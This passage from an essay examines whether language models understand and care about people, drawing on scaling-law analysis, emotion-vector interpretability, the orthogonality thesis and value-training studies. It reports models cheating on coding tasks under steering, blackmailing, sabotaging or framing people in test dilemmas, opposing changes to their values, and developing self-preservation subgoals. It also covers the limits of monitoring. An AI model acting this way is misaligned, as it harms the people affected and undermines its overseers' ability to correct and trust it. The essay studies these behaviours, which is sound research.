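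They also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. As they went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. When they added the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning could stay methodical and show no sign of emotion even as it cheated, so a composed tone doesn't rule out that something like desperation is influencing the behaviour.

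Sofroniew and colleagues point out that emotion vectors are only some of the causes of such behaviour. The vectors' effects are also sometimes counterintuitive. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, and subtracting the "nervous" vector made it more common.

### What this establishes about caring

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If the model is writing about a furious landlord, the vectors represent the landlord's fury, and they may return to the assistant's tone when the story ends. A separate attempt to find a lasting state produced a probe that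 responded to a mix of unrelated text.

The study shows that representations linked to concern can affect what a model does, which is part of what the functional account of caring requires. The Tylenol results show that some of these representations also respond to how a person is actually doing. But nobody has shown that these properties together amount to a motivation to help, and the flattery experiment suggests that the "loving" vector, at least, is not such a motivation.

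The lack of a lasting emotional state does not rule out caring. A friend who is asleep or absorbed in a film still cares about the tenant, because the concern returns when it is needed. A language model can use earlier parts of a conversation each time it writes a new word, so it could bring up the tenant's situation whenever it matters without keeping an emotion active in between. Researchers could test whether it does so reliably by placing a fact about the tenant's welfare early in a long conversation and checking whether it changes the model's activity and advice much later. They could then suppress that activity to see whether the help stops.

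The study offers very little evidence that the model cares, if caring requires feeling. The vectors have a human-like arrangement, with pleasant emotions separated from unpleasant ones and intense from mild, but the model learned from human writing, which already has that arrangement. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that much simpler analyses of language would find something similar. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and any character in a story. If activity along the "sad" vector were sadness, the model would be sad whenever it read about someone sad. That isn't impossible, but it would need separate evidence.

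The argument from life reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Sonnet 4.5 has no heartbeat, hormones, or body to keep within safe limits. Its "desperate" vector became active when it registered how much of its token budget it had used. This looks a little like hunger, though running out of tokens ends a task and doesn't harm the model. In one blackmail run, after the researchers had subtracted the "calm" vector, the model wrote as though it were choosing between blackmail and death. A defender of the argument from life would say that the model had learned from people how a creature with something to lose behaves. This seems fair, since the vectors come largely from pretraining. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. On this reading, a machine can act as dangerously as a desperate creature without having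 a creature's needs.

### An incomplete map

Researchers can say what some directions in a large model do, but they can't list everything that contributes to a reply. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, a goal that had proven difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Lewis Smith and colleagues described in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

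Without a complete account of how a model produces a kind reply, we can't tell how much of the reply depends on the "loving" vector and how much on mechanisms nobody has identified. If one search fails to find lasting concern for people in a model, we also can't conclude that the model has none.

Lindsey says looking inside models is nevertheless becoming more important, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can therefore learn less about its thinking from what it writes. Methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text are improving, and Anthropic uses some of them to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

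Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the mechanisms themselves. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people assumed. When Goodfire switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons also seemed to respond in one kind of context for one recognisable reason. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same is true of their models, because the companies don't publish the designs.

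## Has more computation by itself brought more understanding?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. If compute grew fourfold a year from there, training a leading model in 2026 would take more than $10^{27}$ operations.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that the company used under $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had guessed much higher, so estimates of compute growth that rely on such guesses may be too high for recent years. Capability kept rising anyway, which suggests that other factors contributed substantially.

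### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, the average penalty that pretraining is meant to lower. $N$ is the number of weights in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens it learns from. $E$ is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can always predict whether a tenant's next word will be "flat" or "home". The second term is the extra error from too small a network, and the third is the extra error from too little text. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

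The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

$$1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so ten times the compute pays for about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as much text:

$$1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 \approx 1.865$$

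The error falls by about 0.07, which means the probability the model typically gives to the actual next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. According to the formula, no amount of compute could raise that probability above about 18.5%.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants fitted the data badly. Their own fit put $E$ at about 1.82, $a$ at 0.35 and $b$ at 0.37. With these constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the error by about 0.05.

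Either way, the formula gives only an average, so we can't tell from it which tokens a model gets better at. Suppose one token in 100 depends on grasping the tenant's situation, such as the date by which they must reply. If a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.9 in those places, and improves nowhere else, its average error falls by

$$0.01 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.022$$

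A model could show the same fall in prediction error by getting slightly better at punctuation. A small improvement in prediction might therefore reflect a large gain in understanding or no gain at all.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), separates two claims about scaling. The weak scaling hypothesis is that prediction error falls along a power law as compute grows. This is testable, and would be false if the error stopped falling as compute grew. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls.

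Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because people want lower prediction error mainly for the abilities it is supposed to bring. The strong hypothesis matters more, but nobody could refute its usual form, which doesn't specify which ability will appear or when. If a bigger model still fails to identify which fact in a tenant's message matters, a supporter can say that an even bigger one will succeed. A supporter could make a testable prediction by naming an ability, a test and an amount of compute in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that we have good enough tests for this.

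Nobody seems to have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error. When OpenAI published its models' prediction errors in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had done so.

Some sudden jumps may also come from the way researchers keep score. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that GPT models' jumps in arithmetic disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all five right is $p^5$:

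| Chance per digit | Chance of a correct sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

When a researcher counts only fully correct sums, the model's score stays near zero as computation grows, then jumps. The jump matters to someone who needs the sum, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless. But it's poor evidence that the model has suddenly understood addition.

### The case that scale is enough

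In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a "bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning then overtook those programs by using more computing power. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the basic methods behind today's neural networks existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and better chips.

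Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is strong evidence about capability. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because one of its examples is chess, and Searle refused to count successes like Deep Blue's, which relied on a huge search, as understanding. Sutton also credited the winning programs' methods, which could put more computation to use, rather than computation alone.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that you can't compress the statistics of text without understanding the things in the world that produced them. For example, knowing which facts oblige a judge to refuse an eviction order helps a great deal in predicting how the ruling will end.

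Whether predicting well requires understanding depends on how accurate the predictions must be. A perfect predictor of rulings might have to model the law, but real networks are imperfect and may get most of their accuracy from simpler methods. The small network that learned modular addition did find the general method, but the one that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly hadn't learned a consistent law of gravity. So better prediction can produce a model of the subject, but we can't assume that it has.

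OpenAI came fairly close to testing the effect of size alone in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Tom Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. In one test, LAMBADA, the models had to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess if they have read the whole passage but not if they have read only the last sentence. Without being shown any examples, the smallest model got 42.7% right and the largest 76.2%.

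On another test, of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest model scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was the network's design, which processes text only from left to right. But in 2022 Google's PaLM, which had the same broad design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, did better than chance. PaLM differed in other ways too, so the extra compute may not explain the improvement. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful about declaring that scale will never fix a particular failure.

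### Sutskever's second thoughts

By November 2025, Sutskever was putting much less weight on scale. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Companies liked scaling because they knew more compute and data would get them something, which made it a low-risk investment. But the supply of text is finite, and he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

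His deeper worry was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In his example, he asks a model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When he points out the second bug, it apologises again and brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on hard tests.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so. He suspected that when companies choose what to train on in reinforcement learning, they often take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on.

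People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Moore cites an estimate that an American child has heard between 10 and 50 million words by the age of five. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly 6,000 to 30,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see, touch and talk to people, as Moore points out, and because evolution prepared their brains to learn language. But Sutskever said that even a 15-year-old, who knows less than a model, somehow knows it more deeply.

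Models have since improved at the kind of thing Sutskever doubted, as their rapid progress on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 shows. But the gap between models' benchmark results and their work for Epoch closely resembles the example of the two students. Sutskever's claim was also about scaling, so the improvement counts against it only if scaling caused the improvement.

### Prediction error as a yardstick

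Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. On 22 November he published the prediction errors of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use prediction error in setting shared limits on AI progress.

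Perplexity is the prediction error in another form:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 5 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how closely perplexity still tracks models' apparent performance in real use, though it measures only next-token prediction and not whether a model completes a task.

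*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error in OpenAI's figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the error falls as much in under two months as it used to in a year.

The fall doesn't clearly refute Sutskever, because it's hard to tell how much of it came from scale. OpenAI's chart shows release dates, not training compute, which Raschka regrets. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) gives the plausible explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the extra compute it had acquired in the meantime. If so, the chart shows the combined effect of research and scaling.

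The measurement has weaknesses too. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of text from its own codebase, so a model that had seen more code in training could score better without predicting other kinds of text any better. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) treats this as possible but unlikely.

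On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls prediction error an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, since companies could game it, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His main objection is that the error misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. He set OpenAI's errors beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

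| Model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have nearly the same prediction error but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that we can roughly estimate the least a model can do from its prediction error, but not the most.

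Even for pretraining alone, lower error doesn't always mean more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity score only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The less confident model gets eight right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on those eight and 0.4 on the two it misses. The more confident model gets nine right, giving the correct answer 0.99 each time, but only 0.001 on the one it misses. Its average error is 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the less confident model, even though it gets more answers right.

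Whether any of this measures understanding depends on how one defines understanding. Someone who equates it with compression would take Pachocki's curve seriously, while someone who judges it by reliable behaviour would prefer Kaplan's scores, though these come from benchmarks and share their faults.

### What compute did and what it had help with

Kaplan's comparison allows a rough split between gains from model size and gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model than its predecessors, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in prediction error, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The split is rough because the models differed in other ways, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the scores came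 from different test settings.

The timing also favours reinforcement learning as the source of recent progress. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up in the same way only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same.

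When OpenAI's prediction error began to fall faster in 2026, the capability indexes didn't speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR suggests that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, whereas prediction error concerns one token at a time.

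Better methods have reduced the compute that pretraining needs. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount required to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months. If that rate held, $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would reach the same error as about $5 \times 10^{28}$ in 2020, which would help explain how Anthropic managed with so little compute. But Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had improved prediction more than better methods had between 2012 and 2023. The share due to data is harder to estimate, because companies rarely say what they train on.

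Moore's 2022 forecast extrapolated from scale while holding the method fixed. He calculated from PaLM's results that perfect scores on a range of English-language tests would take $2.59 \times 10^{26}$ operations and perhaps a billion dollars, which he thought infeasible. Anthropic now trains models far more capable than PaLM with less than half that compute.

Compute still matters, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of it. A model has to attempt long tasks many times and learns fairly little from each attempt. Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. So o3's 22 points came with more computation, though without better prediction of text.

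The preview of o3 solved more unseen puzzles from the original ARC set when it could use far more compute on each one. The weights were presumably the same, so only the amount of computation changed. But the gain depended on earlier training that had taught the model to use a long chain of reasoning, and o3 still failed almost all of the harder set that followed.

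## Does concern for people come with intelligence, or must it be trained?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we can't rely on a machine to care about people just because it is intelligent enough to understand their problems. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, as its only final goal.

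### What the orthogonality thesis claims

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent can use this skill in the service of any goal. A standard formula from decision theory helps to show why. An agent chooses the action $a$ that has the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose a chatbot works out that a tenant has a 70% chance of keeping their flat if they go to the hearing and a 10% chance if they don't. If the chatbot's goal is for the tenant to keep the flat, it will tell them to go. If its goal is to empty the flat, it will tell them to stay at home, because that raises the chance of their losing it from 30% to 90%. More intelligence would improve the forecasts, but it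 wouldn't determine which goal the chatbot has.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, an idealized mathematical decision-maker that no real computer could run, but he thinks physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

The same weights hold a language model's knowledge and its dispositions, so its values aren't a separate list that someone could swap for another. Although the formula shows that knowledge and goals can vary independently, they may therefore still be related in a system that people train.

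Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The environment can matter too. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that if others could inspect a machine's goals and refused to deal with cheats, a clever cheat might have a reason to make itself honest. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples to a strong form of the thesis, under which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. These counterexamples don't affect a weaker form, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination of goal and intelligence.

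The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it would still be true if developers who trained models on human writing and rewarded helpful replies nearly always ended up with kind models. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. This is less obvious for language models, which learn a lot about human values from text before developers train them as assistants.

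### Knowing what people want without being moved by it

People's wishes help explain their behavior, so an intelligent machine has a reason to learn about those wishes whether or not it cares about the people. Knowing what a tenant fears is as useful to a landlord who wants the tenant to leave as it is to a friend. In AISI's replays, most of the models often attacked a software project in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would cause real harm.

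Bostrom compares his thesis to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. On this view, believing that a tenant needs help leads someone to act only if they also want to help. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* concludes that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Bostrom's thesis doesn't require Hume to be right, though. Even if beliefs have some power to move us, a strong enough desire could override them, as when someone keeps a wallet they know they should return.

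Bostrom's thesis is about prediction and planning, and a machine could be very good at both without fully understanding the tenant's fear. People who think understanding requires feeling could argue that a machine unmoved by the fear lacks that full understanding, and they may be right.

### Could better reasoning lead to better values?

One reply to Bostrom is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that it is wrong to harm people, and would therefore stop. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out how much has to be true for this to be guaranteed:

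- there are objective moral truths (moral realism);
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are (a form of moral cognitivism);
- any such agent that knows them will act on them (a form of moral internalism).

Philosophers dispute all of these. Even if it is objectively true that nobody should evict a family over a clerical error, a machine might be unable to discover this, or might know it and evict them anyway. The true morality would also have to favour people as we hope. If it required as much pleasure as possible in the universe, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with beings easier to please.

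Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine could be a superb planner without the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still plan very well, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. The example makes it plausible that skill at planning needn't bring moral insight, though a moral realist can still hope that the two will usually develop together.

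Reasoning can improve values even if there are no moral facts, by showing people that their own values conflict. Someone who would be outraged if their sister lost her home over a clerical error may realise that a stranger deserves the same protection. But this works only on someone who already cares about somebody. The sand-counting machine has no concern for anyone, so an argument could not extend that concern to others.

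Bostrom also gives a reason to expect intelligence to make goals harder to change. An agent that gave up its final goal would be less likely to achieve it, so a far-sighted agent will usually try to keep the goal it has. An agent that wants to become more compassionate would be an exception, but it already wants something good.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs. It therefore considers Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine turning the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic.

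A case that Ilya Sutskever described in his November 2025 interview with Patel gives this view some support. A man lost all emotion after brain damage. He remained articulate and could still solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Practical intelligence may therefore depend on valuing some things over others, but those things need not include other people's welfare. A cat's intelligence, for example, serves its own needs and not those of the mice it hunts.

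### Sutskever on empathy

In the same interview, Sutskever proposed that companies aim for an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He suggested that people feel empathy, even for animals, because we model others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", since that is most efficient. A mind could use the machinery for its own pain to work out what someone else's pain is like, and might feel some distress in the process.

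Sutskever said that care for sentient life still "needs to be achieved", not that it would arise without effort, and he hedged about whether it was the best aim. His suggestion also depends on AI systems being sentient, which nobody has established. It relies on efficiency too, so more compute could make such care less likely. A system with plenty of spare capacity could model others separately from itself.

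There is some evidence that models use the same machinery to represent themselves and others. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same emotion vectors represent the feelings of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. But a shared representation doesn't guarantee a wish to help. Yoshida and Man's agents could learn to read a partner's hunger from their own, much as Sutskever describes, but this ability alone gave them little motivation to relieve it.

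Patel argued that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so a machine that cared about sentient life in general might give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that this was possible. He thought capping the power of the most powerful systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

Sutskever's views on evolution give another reason to doubt that concern comes automatically with intelligence. He feels strongly that evolution built in people's social desires, such as the wish to be in good standing with others, but he finds it mysterious how it did so. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because the nose detects the chemicals. No comparable sensor detects good standing, which the brain has to work out from many clues. He considered whether evolution makes us care about whatever activates a fixed place in the brain, but rejected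 the idea because children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

If evolution had to build in a desire to be well regarded by others, it may have had to build in concern for them too. Developers face a similar difficulty, because a chatbot has no sensor that detects whether a person is all right.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, thinks we will have to make AI care about us. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any other goal. He doesn't think people can dominate a machine much more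 intelligent than they are. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

He also thinks the instinct would last, because most such machines wouldn't want to lose it and let us die. This applies Bostrom's point that goals are hard to change, but to a good goal. The proposal is consistent with the orthogonality thesis because it assumes a superintelligent machine could have maternal concern but won't necessarily have it.

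Hinton's comparison describes a goal for developers, but nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into a machine. Mothers have hormones, bodies and a long evolutionary history, and some still neglect or harm their children.

The aim is also doubtful. Babies influence their mothers, but they don't have the control over their own lives that adults want. A mother takes the scissors away however loudly the baby protests. She also expects the baby to grow up, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligent machine. Mothers also put their own children first. A machine as devoted to its owner as a mother is to her child could be ruthless towards everyone else. If its owner were a landlord, his tenants might be worse off than with a machine that didn't care about anyone.

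Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a machine could give the tenant sound advice without any maternal feeling. The advice might be enough for the tenant, but it wouldn't show that the machine cared.

### Do larger models have better values?

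If good values came with intelligence, we would expect more capable models to have better ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the right to own property. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

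For each model, they estimated a utility for every outcome, which is a number for how much the model favours it. The estimated chance that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ measures how much that utility varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. A model's choices aren't coherent if no set of utilities fits them well.

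More capable models had more coherent preferences. They were less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the rate of such cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so better in larger models.

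Some of the preferences were troubling. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed but, more encouragingly, were generally less favorable to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

The rates of exchange between lives are less direct than they sound. For $N$ people from country $X$, the researchers fitted the curve

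$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

and compared the curves for different countries. Suppose the slope $a$ is 0.5 for both Americans and Japanese, and $b$ is 1.15 higher for Japanese. The number of American lives worth one Japanese life is then

$$e^{1.15/0.5} \approx 10$$

If the gap in $b$ were 0.8, the ratio would be about 5, so a modest error in the fitted curves can produce a large error in the ratio. The bias may still be real, but we can be more confident in its direction than in the exact ratio.

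Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is, as it did for most of the models in Wasson and colleagues' study of moral rankings. Mazeika and colleagues' tests with open questions are some evidence that the preferences aren't just a product of averaging, as is Wang and colleagues' finding that models have stable preferences among tasks.

### Why coherent preferences aren't the same as caring

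A model's preferences are coherent if they are consistent with one another, whatever it prefers. A landlord who always prefers more rent to less, and any amount of rent to a tenant's comfort, has coherent preferences. The machine that played a recorded heartbeat does too, if it always preferred to detect a heartbeat.

People who care can also be incoherent. A father with two children in trouble may think at breakfast that he should visit his daughter and at lunch that he should visit his son, without caring less about either. If a third child needed him too, his choices might form a cycle. Coherence still matters, because the functional account requires a stable motivation. If a model's preference for the tenant's welfare reversed whenever someone reworded the question, we would have little reason to say it cared.

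Greater coherence can therefore make a motivation more dependable, whether it is good or bad. To find out whether a model is motivated by people's good, we have to look at what it prefers and whether that preference still guides it when it has a task to finish. Mazeika and colleagues studied what models prefer, and their findings give little support to the hope that good values come with intelligence.

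### Teaching reasons

Some developers now try to teach concern for people directly. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wants Claude to be able to tell people things that are hard to hear without being harsh. She describes this as "a way of exemplifying care for the person" (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which training methods improve conduct in situations that the training doesn't cover. They tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in invented dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Without extra training, it took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. They then compared several kinds of training:

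| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The modest fall to 15% is surprising because every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. To produce examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as opposing deception and objecting openly to rules it considered unjust. They removed these instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant weighed its ethical obligations, whereas in many of the earlier ones it just ignored the temptation.

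In the advice examples, the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only had to talk it through. Training on these examples had about the same effect as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas much closer to those in the test. It also improved the model's conduct most on a broader automated check. The quality of the answers was crucial, because misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why.

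Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also helped. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

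Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came largely from a gap in training. Sonnet 4 had learned to behave well in chats but had little comparable training for work with tools. It seemed to treat these dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and act as AI characters often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, but weaker evidence that it learned to care. In a sample of its reasoning after the advice training, the model recognises that exposing an executive's affair could destroy his marriage, but most of its case against blackmail concerns privacy, integrity and legitimate authority. Someone could refuse blackmail for those reasons without caring what happened to the executive. Models trained on the constitution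 also gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed and when they asked what the model itself believed, so the training had apparently not made them identify fully with Claude.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May experiments, which found large differences between methods but covered a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models, and said they had no systematic evidence of how the methods would work as models grew. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another promising method, which improves how well later training generalizes by first teaching a model the content of the document that sets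 out how it should behave.

### Training for a high score

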